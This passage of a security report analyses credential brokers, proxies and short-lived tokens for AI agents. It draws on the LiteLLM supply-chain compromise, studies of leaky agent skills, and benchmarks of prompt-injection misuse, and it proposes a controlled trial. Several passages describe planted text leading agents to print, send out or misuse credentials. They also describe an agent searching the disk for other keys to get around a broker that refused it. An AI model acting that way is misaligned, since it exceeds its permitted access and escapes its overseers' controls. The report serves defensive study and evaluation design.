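| What the broker can observe | Every request and response | Requests for tokens | Requests for keys |
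| What a thief can take from the agent | At most a token for the proxy | A working token until it expires | The real key until somebody revokes it |
| If the broker fails | Calls stop at once | Calls stop as tokens expire | Calls continue, but the revocation may not happen |

Hartman rates the delay as high for proxying and low for minting, but he gives no measurements. Which is faster depends on how often the agent uses each token. If minting a token takes 200 milliseconds and a proxy adds 5 milliseconds to each call, minting is faster only after 40 calls with the same token. The customer's task needs only a few calls to each system, so a proxy would probably be faster. An agent that makes thousands of calls to one service would benefit from minting.

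The difference in reliability is also smaller than Hartman suggests. He lists the proxy, but not the minting broker, as a single point of failure. However, an agent with 60-second tokens can't work for more than a minute after the broker goes down. A company that shortens its tokens for security therefore depends more heavily on the broker.

The clearest advantage of proxying is visibility. After minting a token, the broker can't count or inspect the agent's calls and has to rely on the service's logs. A proxy can enforce limits as the agent works. Sweeney's sample permission allows ten calls and responses of up to 10 megabytes each, compared with the 34,800 calls that a script could make in 58 minutes. Such limits still need thought, because ten responses of that size could hold the whole 100-megabyte customer table from the earlier example.

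### Which facts should decide

The choice depends mainly on whether the model can run commands where the token is. If it can, planted text can make it print or copy the token, so a proxy on another machine is safer. If a separate tool server makes the calls and offers the model only a few fixed operations, a short-lived token on that server is nearly as well protected as it would be behind a proxy. HashiCorp's design for Bob works this way.

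The target service may leave little choice. If it accepts only a fixed key, the company needs a proxy or, as a last resort, has to lend the agent the key. If it issues short-lived, narrow tokens, minting one for the agent is reasonable, especially if the service also checks a sender constraint. A company should find out each service's shortest token lifetime and narrowest scope, and whether revocation works, because these differ even between the large platforms.

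Whether an agent should hold a token depends more on the damage it could do than on the length of its task. An agent that reads one public file could hold a 15-minute token for that file with little risk. An agent that can issue refunds needs a proxy or another check on each call, because it could do a lot of harm in even three minutes. There is a stronger case for minting a token for the agent when it has to move large amounts of data quickly and would overload a proxy.

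To handle the customer's complaint, the company could mint AWS credentials that cover only the uploaded file and keep them in the tool that fetches it. For GitHub, the broker could instead obtain a one-hour token for the repository and add it to the agent's requests itself. The agent would then hold no GitHub token, and the broker could refuse any request not needed to create the branch or open the pull request.

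## Whether a broker concentrates the risk or can be bypassed

If a broker holds the GitHub App's private key and can obtain AWS credentials for the import agent, it can probably do the same for every other agent in the company. Attackers who take over an agent then find no lasting key, but they can reach whatever any agent can reach if they take over the broker. Supporters say one server is easier to protect than hundreds of copies of secrets. Critics worry about what happens if that server is compromised, and about agents that bypass it.

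### One guarded store or many copies

Suppose a company has 200 agents on separate machines, all with copies of the same three keys, and each machine has a 2 percent chance of leaking them in a year. The chance that at least one machine leaks them is

*1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98*

A broker with the same 2 percent yearly chance would leak the keys about once in 50 years. The company can also give one server protection that it couldn't afford for 200. It can keep email and uploaded files away from the broker, restrict its network connections and have someone watch its log.

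The critics have a better case if each agent has its own keys. With three different keys on each machine, the company would expect to lose 12 of its 600 keys a year. A broker with a 2 percent annual chance of failure has the same expected loss, but a single failure loses all 600 keys, compared with three for a single machine. A company that already gives its agents separate, narrow credentials therefore gains less from a broker and has to make it much safer than an ordinary machine.

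These calculations assume that machines are compromised independently. If they all install the same software, one malicious update can steal every machine's keys on the same day, so the averages overstate the protection from spreading keys across machines.

The damage from a compromised broker also depends on which part the attacker controls. Hartman rates a takeover of the delivery point, the part that handles credentials, as the only critical threat among the 11 he lists. He counts the separate decision point as a protection, because an attacker in the delivery point can't approve requests. But in his design the delivery point checks the approvals and has access to the vault, so an attacker who runs code there could skip the check and read one credential after another. The vault could prevent this by verifying each signed approval itself before releasing a credential.

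A broker that issues temporary credentials can also create new ones. Vault's database account, for example, can create users, so an attacker who obtained it could add a user that no lease covers. After such a break-in, the company would have to replace the stored keys and search each service for accounts the attacker had created.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Hartman's main example of the danger a broker should remove is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects a company's applications to several model providers and holds a key for each. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), where developers get Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to the attackers'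 server. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the later version was enough to trigger the theft, even if no program used LiteLLM.

The attackers could publish these versions because LiteLLM kept a standing secret where other software could read it. According to the company's account in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a security scanner that the same attackers, a group called TeamPCP, had already compromised. All the build steps shared one environment, and LiteLLM's publishing credentials were in its environment variables, so the scanner could read them.

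Trivy had been compromised in a similar way. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the break-in to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, which took a privileged personal access token from Trivy's GitHub workflows in late February. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the attacker may have seen the new ones. Rotation fails if the attacker can still read the new credentials where they are stored, and this would also be a problem after a broker is compromised.

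LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the time from upload to quarantine as 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer period fits PyPI's figures better, because at its average of about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 downloads, even if every installer had chosen the newest version. The download count includes repeated automatic builds, so it doesn't give the number of victims.

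### Checking the loss figures

Hartman repeats an estimate that the campaign took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 "corporate identities". LiteLLM's notice contains no total. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites the malware researchers vx-underground for 500,000 infected machines, but elsewhere uses the same number for stolen credentials. A BleepingComputer article that Fixed Intel reposted refers to about 500,000 data transfers, many of them duplicates, but BleepingComputer couldn't confirm the number.

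In August 2026, security companies described data they had obtained from the campaign. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports a 153 GB archive. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) refers to about 434,000 potentially exposed build pipelines, but the company told The Hacker News (2026) that it had counted captured files and transfers without working out how many distinct pipelines they came from.

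| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Hartman | 500,000 | Corporate identities |
| Unit 42 | 500,000 | Machines in one passage, credentials in another |
| BleepingComputer's sources | 500,000 | Transfers of data, with many duplicates |
| InfoStealers | 433,909 | Files, of which 118,829 point to 2,488 company domains |
| SOCRadar | 2,188 | Organizations with individual records |

The evidence supports the theft of several hundred thousand files containing data from more than 2,000 organizations, but not Hartman's figure for identities. Nobody has established how many of the credentials worked, and a company's name in the data doesn't prove that anyone used its keys.

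Much of the loss also happened before the LiteLLM packages existed. SOCRadar found that 95 percent of the organizations in its records first appeared before 24 March, and that the earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers published their version of Trivy. These dates suggest that most of the files came from the Trivy compromise, although InfoStealers attributes them to machines that ran LiteLLM.

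Some later harm is better established. The Hacker News reports that the security company Checkmarx lost control of GitHub repositories through credentials from the Trivy attack, and that the recruiting company Mercor confirmed unauthorized activity after installing a malicious LiteLLM version. The European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission AWS account and take about 91.7 GB of compressed data.

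Hartman rightly concludes that collecting long-lived keys in one process is dangerous. An injecting proxy also collects keys this way, so the incident is a warning to broker makers too. The official container image for the LiteLLM gateway used fixed versions of its dependencies and was not affected, while companies that automatically installed the newest package were exposed. PyPI also recommends waiting before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have excluded both malicious versions, though it can also delay urgent security fixes.

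### Would other credentials have reduced the loss?

LiteLLM could have replaced its publishing token with PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a form of federation in which PyPI accepts the build platform's identity and issues a short-lived token. A stolen token would soon have expired, but the malicious scanner might have used it immediately if it ran in the same job as the release. The company therefore needed to separate scanning from publishing as well, and Dholakia and Jaff describe plans to do both.

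Short credential lifetimes would have helped the companies whose keys the malware collected, and helped them more as time passed. According to The Hacker News, the FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the theft. An AWS session token from March would have expired by then, while an access key would still work unless somebody had revoked it. Short lifetimes would have helped less against malware that stayed on the machine, because it could collect each new token as it arrived. SOCRadar describes a backdoor of this kind that kept running after PyPI had quarantined the packages.

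Sender-constrained tokens would have helped only if the matching keys had been stored in a security chip or on another machine, because the malware also collected private keys from files.

Keeping keys in a vault wouldn't have been enough either. Willison's list of the files the malware collected includes `~/.vault-token`, where Vault's command-line tool saves a user's login. The thief could have used that login to request more credentials if Vault was reachable from their computer. With an injecting proxy on a separate machine, the malware would have found only placeholders and a session token for the proxy.

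### Ways around the broker

Suppose Ana tries out the import agent on her own laptop. The broker holds the agent's GitHub token, but the laptop also has a `~/.git-credentials` file containing Ana's login. Planted text could make the agent push code with that login. The push would go directly to GitHub, which would allow anything Ana may do, and the broker would have no record of the push.

An agent may also bypass the broker without any attacker involved. If the broker refuses a request, the agent might search the disk for another key to finish its task, much as the 12 agents got around their restriction to one hotel.

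The company should therefore run the agent in an environment that contains none of its users' credential files. It should also revoke the old keys at GitHub and AWS when it introduces the broker, because deleting a file doesn't disable copies of the keys in backups and logs.

Hartman adds that the agent must have no network connection to the vault behind the broker, no permission to read its secrets and no access to its files. The coding agent in HashiCorp's tutorial wouldn't meet these conditions, because it fetches Danielle's GitHub token with `vault read`.

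Infisical's advice to block every route out of the agent's network except the proxy applies to other brokers too. Hartman also suggests making the company's DNS return the broker's address when an agent looks up a protected service. That is weaker by itself, because an agent that already has the service's IP address can skip the lookup.

These restrictions conflict with Hartman's preference for minting. An agent with a minted token calls GitHub directly, so a firewall that blocked direct calls would also block legitimate ones. A company that uses a proxy can block direct calls, but one that mints tokens has to rely more on removing other keys and checking logs afterwards.

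To check for bypass, the company compares the service's log with the broker's:

| Service's log | Proxy's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request opened at 10:02 | Same request at 10:02 | The agent used the broker |
| Branch deleted at 10:05 | No entry | Somebody used a credential outside the broker |
| No entry | Request sent at 10:09 | The service refused the request or doesn't log it |

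If the broker issues tokens, it has no such log of calls, so investigators would have to check whether each call in the service's log used one of them. The comparison also depends on how much the service logs and how quickly. It can't detect misuse through the broker, because a hijacked agent's requests appear in both logs.

Hartman also recommends canary credentials, which are decoys that no legitimate program uses. If anyone reads or tries one, the broker raises an alarm and ends the session. The alarm may reveal a search for keys before the intruder finds a real one, but an agent that goes straight to a known file won't trigger it.

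### When the broker or its log fails

Hartman wants the broker to fail closed, meaning that it issues no credentials when it can't make its normal checks:

| What fails | What the broker does |
|---|---|
| Decision point, delivery point or vault | Refuses all new credentials |
| Audit log | Refuses all new credentials |
| Human approval service | Continues low-risk requests and refuses the rest |
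| SPIRE | Starts no new sessions, but accepts existing identities until they expire |

Because of the rule for the log, an attacker can't collect credentials unobserved by disabling the log first. But anyone who can overload the log can stop every agent from getting new credentials.

Refusing access when a component fails can disrupt work even without an attack. Suppose the decision point, delivery point, vault and log each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently. All four are then working about 99.6 percent of the time, which means about 35 hours of downtime a year, compared with 9 hours for one component. An hour's delay matters little to a customer whose import has already failed. For an agent that repairs broken servers, the refusal could prolong an outage, and if the broker runs on those same servers, the agent can't get the access it needs to repair the broker.

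Hartman provides emergency access, known as break-glass, for such cases. Two people must authorize it together. It bypasses the decision point, ends after 30 minutes by default and requires a review afterwards. But it still has to write to the audit log and get the credential from the vault, so it doesn't help if either is down. For those failures a company would need an emergency credential outside the broker. That would be a standing secret, so the company should keep it offline, require two people to retrieve it and replace it after each use.

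A company could have fewer emergencies by letting the broker store log entries locally for a few minutes while it allows only low-risk reads. But an attacker who controls the broker could delete those entries before they reach the main log.

Hartman lists pressure to keep systems running as a threat because it leads people to bypass the broker without documenting it. An engineer who needs a fix during an outage might paste a GitHub token into the agent's `.env` file and forget it once the broker recovers. Bad configuration can also lead to this, since a developer on a deadline might respond to a failure like that of Corvic's FRED connector by putting the key in the code. Official exceptions therefore need to expire automatically and be quick to obtain, or people will keep making unofficial ones.

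### Brokers run by a supplier

A company can also pay a supplier to run the broker. In the hosted version that Hartman describes, the customer runs only the software that identifies its agents, while the supplier runs the decision and delivery points, the vault and the log. A specialist may protect these better than a small company could. For example, the March attack didn't affect LiteLLM's hosted service, but it did affect some customers who had installed the package themselves. But a compromise of the supplier may affect all its customers at once, and a mistake in keeping customers separate could give one access to another's credentials.

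Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had an incident of this kind in 2024. Around the start of June, it disclosed unauthorized access to the secrets that developers store there for Spaces, the small applications it hosts, and advised affected users to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the intruders copied or used every secret. Short-lived credentials would have limited later use of any copies, and an application that used federation would have had no key in the store. But many of the services that Spaces call may accept only fixed keys, which would rule out both remedies.

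Drift, a chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft, also had access to many customers' systems. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from its integrations and used them to take data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records, without having to break into each customer's own network. Short-lived access tokens would have reduced the loss only if the attackers couldn't also obtain the refresh tokens used to get new ones. Sender-constrained tokens would have helped if Salesforce had checked that the sender held the matching key and Drift had stored those keys separately from the tokens.

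Customers of a hosted broker can limit their exposure by giving it narrow permissions and keeping their most dangerous credentials elsewhere. They should also be able to revoke the supplier's access at GitHub or AWS without the supplier's help. The supplier also runs the broker's log, so customers need their own copy of it, along with the target services' logs, to detect calls missing from the supplier's records.

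## What has been measured, and the trial that is missing

Researchers have much better measurements of how agents leak credentials than of how well the remedies work. The largest study examined thousands of add-on modules and recorded how each one exposed its keys. But none of the studies described so far sets up the same agent with a stored key, a leased token and a broker in turn, and attacks each setup.

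### How 520 skills leaked credentials

A skill is an add-on module that combines written instructions for the model with code for it to run. Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, an open marketplace, on 12 February 2026, when it listed 170,226 skills. They drew a stratified random sample of 17,022, or one in ten, and searched it for leaks in three stages.

1. Static filtering. Software searched the descriptions and code for signs of credentials, such as the prefix `ghp_` of a GitHub token. It kept descriptions that mentioned sending, storing or logging a credential, and code that passed one to a network, logging or file function. This left 3,156 skills.
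2. Sandbox runs. The researchers ran each remaining skill with Claude Code in an isolated container. They supplied mock credentials with a unique marker, so that they could trace any leak to its skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with planted instructions in something it read. In 1,427 skills they saw suspicious behaviour in at least two ordinary runs or one attacked run.
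3. Manual review. Three researchers compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They judged 907 skills harmless, 437 vulnerable through carelessness and 83 malicious.

The 520 affected skills are 3.1 percent of the sample and contain 1,708 separate issues. The true share may be higher, because 8,343 skills contained none of the keywords and never ran in the sandbox. The code analysis also stops tracking a secret when a program copies it from one variable to another. The security company Snyk found credential-exposing flaws in 283 (7.1 percent) of the 3,984 skills on another marketplace, ClawHub. Snyk used its own scanner and definitions, so the two rates don't show which marketplace is safer.

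Most of the careless leaks came from logging. Chen and colleagues classify 1,007 issues as information exposure, mainly debugging output. That is 73.5 percent of the 1,371 issues in vulnerable skills and 59 percent of all 1,708 issues. Typically, the developer printed a token while testing and forgot to remove the line. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), a study of 10,655 MCP servers, describes the same habit among server developers, who add detailed logging to code that handles tokens and keys.

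Chen and colleagues classify 466 of the 520 skills as exploitable because they leaked a credential while running. The other 54 only had a credential written into their files. The paper describes the 466 as leaking during normal execution, but its counts suggest that this is too strong. In 237 skills, a leak appeared in at most one of the three ordinary runs and needed planted text to appear reliably, so no more than 283 skills leaked consistently without an attack. The runs used mock credentials, so they show only that a leak was possible and can't measure how often criminals have stolen real keys this way.

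Deleting a published secret often comes too late. Chen and colleagues report that developers removed hardcoded credentials from 107 repositories, although their stated repair rate of 91.6 percent would mean about 98. The same credentials survived in more than 50 forks, copies of the repositories that other people had made.

### What a vault, federation or a broker would change

Chen and colleagues tested no credential designs. The effects below are therefore inferences from how the leaks happened and how the designs work, assuming that the skill's user or the user's company runs the design correctly.

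| Leakage pattern | Issues | Vault with leases | Federation | Injecting proxy |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | 1,007 | Printed credential expires | Printed credential expires | Prevents most cases |
| Hardcoded credentials | 249 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Insecure storage | 110 | Exposed credential expires | Often leaves no key to expose | Prevents most cases |
| Artifact leakage | 5 | Saved credential expires | Saved credential expires | Prevents some cases |
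| Remote exploitation | 176 | Intruder can request new leases | Intruder can request new tokens | Intruder can use the key but not copy it |
| Defense evasion | 116 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Credential compromise | 28 | Stolen credential expires | Stolen credential expires | Protects brokered keys only |
| Data exfiltration | 12 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Resource hijacking | 4 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
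| Persistence | 1 | No effect | No effect | No effect |

An agent can't print a key that only the broker holds, so the forgotten debugging line would print a placeholder. With a vault, it would print a database password that works until the lease ends.

Some logging leaks would get past a simple proxy. The skill that printed a user's Google tokens had obtained them through Google's login, so the broker would have to handle the login as well as the renewals.

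Hardcoded credentials belong to the skill's developer, who has published them in the source code, where anyone can read them whether or not the user has a broker. One web-scraping skill contained a set of session cookies and attached them to every request made by everyone who installed it. The developer could instead ask users to supply their own credentials, or keep the key on a server that makes the call for them, which amounts to a broker on the developer's side. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI-assisted coding in 72 percent of the hardcoded cases. They give no comparable share for other skills, so this doesn't establish that coding assistants cause the mistake.

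One example of insecure storage is passing a key as a command-line argument, which other programs on the machine may be able to read. Passing a placeholder instead of the key is harmless. Federation often removes the need to pass either, because a cloud provider's library can find its temporary credentials on its own.

Artifact leakage covers secrets left in temporary files, caches and command histories. One skill for packaging Mac apps wrote a private signing key to `/tmp/dev.key`. A proxy for web requests wouldn't have protected the key, because the skill signed the app on the user's own machine. Protecting it would require a signing service or a security chip.

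If the proxy prevented every case of information exposure and insecure storage, it would remove 1,117 of the 1,371 careless issues, or 81 percent. This is an upper limit, because there are exceptions like the Google tokens.

The designs protect less against malicious skills. In remote exploitation, the attacker gets control of the agent's environment, often through a connection that accepts outside commands. The attacker can then use whatever access the agent has, although a proxy still prevents them from obtaining the key. A firewall that allows only approved destinations might cut the connection, but it could do that with any of the designs.

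Defense evasion only disguises the harmful code. For instance, a skill called bybit-trading hid a command that downloaded a script, which displayed a fake macOS password window. Anyone who typed a password there would lose it, regardless of which credentials the agent used. Chen and colleagues count fake password prompts like this one as credential compromise, along with the theft of environment variables and SSH keys. A broker keeps API keys out of the environment, but protecting SSH keys requires a broker that also handles SSH, like the one Jin and colleagues built.

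The data exfiltration cases include keyloggers and a skill whose logo contained a script for stealing browser cookies. A proxy for API keys doesn't protect browser logins. In resource hijacking, the attacker installs software to mine cryptocurrency, and mining needs no credential. An attacker seeking persistence plants new access, such as an extra SSH key, to return later.

### Counts of leaked secrets

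The most widely quoted counts come from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, and they depend on what its detectors recognize. *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) reports 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81 percent.

The growth rate depends on which edition of the report the 2024 count comes from. Kenney and colleagues quote GitGuardian's previous count of 23,770,171 secrets, but the new report's chart shows about 21 million. The increase from the previous count would be 20.5 percent. The company also says public commits grew by 43 percent, so the number of secrets per commit fell, by about 6 percent on its new figures.

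In a press release, GitGuardian (2026) reports that about 3.2 percent of commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets, twice the GitHub average. The company adds that people without formal training may ignore warnings or ask the tool to include a key, so the difference may come partly from who uses the tool.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files. According to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), 2,117 of them, or about 9 percent, were valid. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53 percent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5 percent used OAuth.

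The figure most relevant to short-lived credentials is that 64 percent of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in 2026. Many owners evidently don't revoke leaked keys, and an expiry date would disable those keys automatically. But none of these counts shows how many of the secrets agents used, or how many attackers used.

### What attack tests have measured

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that hold credentials themselves. The researchers gave seven models invented account details and led them to fake login pages in a local simulator. When the user supplied the link and asked the agent to log in, the models sent details to the fake site in 19.9 to 76.7 percent of cases. These rates come from the site's log, not from the agents' own reports.

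The study also paired every fake page with a genuine one. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked details in 31.2 percent of cases when told to log in, but in only 1.8 percent when told to sort an inbox. In the inbox test, however, it left 88.3 percent of genuine requests uncompleted. Testing only fake pages would have made the model look far safer in the inbox test without showing how often it failed to complete genuine requests.

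An injecting proxy would take the choice of destination away from the model, so it should reject a misspelled domain every time. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test one. Their "vault policy" is an instruction to the model, and nothing enforces it. In their tests, the most effective trick against nearly every model was to use the correct host name over an unencrypted connection, which would also get past a proxy that checked only the name.

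*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) comes closest to comparing designs on misuse. It tests five small models in 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After a model read planted text, Hagverdiyev recorded its next request and sent that identical request to services with four kinds of authorization. This method, which he calls paired replay, prevents a lucky choice by the model from making one kind of authorization look better than another.

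With a broad bearer token, 8.9 to 37.8 percent of the models' valid decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. Limiting the token to the task's actions and resources reduced the share to zero, so adding DPoP's proof of a private key or a separate policy service made no further difference.

This is good evidence for narrow permissions, but it doesn't compare vaults with brokers. The broad and limited tokens differed in what they allowed, not in where the agent kept them, and Hagverdiyev didn't ask the models to steal a token. Every attack he counted went beyond what the limited token allowed. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), by contrast, an attack told an agent with a limited token to delete a file that the token covered, and the agent did so in 31 of 42 trials. No agent deleted a file outside its token's limits, although a simpler check of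 file paths would have allowed 34 attempts that used disguised links.

Misuse rates vary too much between studies for a single number to describe them. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four larger models with 500 attacks each in two kinds of agent. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55 percent of the time in one kind and 79.05 percent in the other. The tools, attacks and models all differed from Hagverdiyev's, so a trial of credential designs needs its own baseline.

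### Five open questions

| Question | Nearest evidence | What the studies so far leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Do leaks fall after a company adopts a design? | Counts of secrets and reports of incidents | The same companies before and after, with others for comparison |
| Can outsiders break a broker? | Tests by the brokers' own developers | Attacks by independent testers |
| Does misuse differ between designs? | Hagverdiyev's broad and limited tokens | Misuse when all designs have the same permissions |
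| Do agents complete fewer tasks? | Kodathala's and Hempel and colleagues' tests of policy checks | The effect of a lease or proxy by itself |
| How often must people approve something? | Yan's simulated agent | Approvals during weeks of real work |

Kenney and colleagues list independent penetration testing of their vault as future work. On approvals, Hagverdiyev also cites PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the user's request. It authorized 71 of 100 tasks without asking the user anything, and all 100 when the requests were more precise. How often users are asked for approval may therefore depend as much on how they write requests as on the broker.

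New designs are appearing faster than tests of them. Ganesan's own proposal gives an agent a separate hardware-protected key for each service, within limits that a person signs. He compares the design on paper with five past incidents but has not yet built a full implementation.

### A trial with four arms

The missing trial would give the same model the same tasks and change only how it gets access. The tasks could be variations on the customer's failed import, with different customers, files and faults.

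| Arm | What the agent's environment contains | What checks each call |
|---|---|---|
| Static key | A key that works throughout the trial | The service |
| Leased token | A token that expires after 15 minutes | The service |
| Injecting proxy | A placeholder and a session token for the proxy | The service and a rule about the destination |
| Proxy with per-operation authorization | The same placeholder and session token | The service, the destination rule and a check of the exact operation |

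The key, the token and the credential behind both proxies must have identical rights at the service. Otherwise the trial would mostly repeat Hagverdiyev's comparison of permissions. A fifth arm could combine the static key with the operation check, to test the claim that an agent holding the key could bypass the check and that the check therefore needs a broker.

The trial should test extraction and misuse with separate attacks. In an extraction attack, the testers instruct the agent to find its credential and send it out. The attack succeeds if a computer outside the company can then use the credential to make an authenticated call. The testers should try the stolen credential after one minute, one hour and one day, because the leased token may do as badly as the static key at one minute and as well as the proxy after a day. They should count stolen proxy session tokens separately, because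 these work only through the proxy.

A misuse attack tells the agent to do something the user didn't ask for. The testers would judge success from the service's records, for example by checking whether another customer's data appeared in a pull request. Some attacks should break a rule that the operation check can express, such as which record the agent may read, and others should hide the harm in permitted text. If all the attacks were of one kind, the check's measured performance would depend largely on which kind was chosen.

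On the arguments so far, misuse should be about equally common with the static key, the leased token and the ordinary proxy. If the proxy appeared to reduce it, the likeliest explanation would be that some calls had failed for other reasons. Several controls would catch errors like this:

- Each attack goes into the comparison only if testers have shown that it can succeed with the static key. Jin and colleagues' misuse test lacked such attacks.
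- Each run includes a legitimate authenticated call. The failed connector in the Corvic experiments leaked nothing, but it also did no work.
- Each task also runs with harmless text in place of the attack, so that the testers can count uncompleted tasks and wrongly refused calls.
- Independent attackers know how each design works and have the same time to attack each one. The makers configure their own products, so that nobody can blame a poor result on the setup.
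- The testers reset every service between runs and fix the model's version and output limit.

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, raising the output limit from 500 to 4,096 tokens increased the number of legitimate requests completed from 120 to 144 out of 150. It also increased harmful deletions from 31 to 36 out of 42.

The testers could add Hagverdiyev's paired replay, sending each recorded request through all four arms to see which requests each design stops. They would still need complete runs, because an agent whose request is refused may look for another way to do the task.

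### How many runs the trial needs

Suppose that no extraction attack succeeds against the proxy. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5 percent:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---:|---:|
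| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a company's agent meets one such attack a week, a perfect score in 100 trials is therefore consistent with a proxy that never fails or one that leaks about three times in two years. With 3,000 trials and no leaks, the worst rate consistent with the result would be about one leak in 19 years.

The trials must be independent, and repeated runs of the same attack are not. Hagverdiyev ran each scenario ten times, for 1,280 attacked runs per model. The width of his confidence intervals implies that these runs gave about as much information as 125 to 165 independent runs. At that ratio, 3,000 runs built from 300 attacks would support a bound nearer to 1 percent than 0.1 percent.

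Writing 3,000 attacks that really differ would take much longer than running the trial. Four arms with 3,000 attacks each make 12,000 runs, and at five minutes a run, 50 agents working in parallel would finish in 20 hours. The bound would still apply only to attacks like those in the trial, and a real attacker who finds an attack that works can reuse it.

Comparing arms can take far fewer runs. If per-operation authorization cuts successful misuse from 30 to 10 percent, about 60 independent attacks per arm give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall in completed tasks from 90 to 85 percent takes nearly 700 tasks per arm. A small trial could detect a large security benefit but miss a drop in completed tasks that users would notice every day.

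Human approval needs a separate experiment, because a person can't take part in thousands of automated runs. Each participant should see one harmful request among many ordinary ones, because someone who has just caught an attack will look more carefully at the next request. If about 14 percent of people reject the harmful request, as in the study Anthropic published, a study with about 180 participants would estimate that share to within five percentage points. The researchers should also record how long each decision takes and how many legitimate requests people refuse.

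### What only a company can measure

A laboratory trial leaves out engineers who paste a key into a file during an outage and administrators who never revoke old keys. A large company could study both behaviors by giving its teams the credential broker in random order over a year and comparing teams that have it with teams still waiting.

Break-ins would probably be too rare to compare. The company could instead count the valid secrets that a scanner finds on agents' machines and in their logs, the calls to each service that have no matching entry in the broker's log, and the hours when agents couldn't work. It should use the same scanner on both groups from the start, because a team that begins scanning only when it gets the broker will seem to have more leaks than before.
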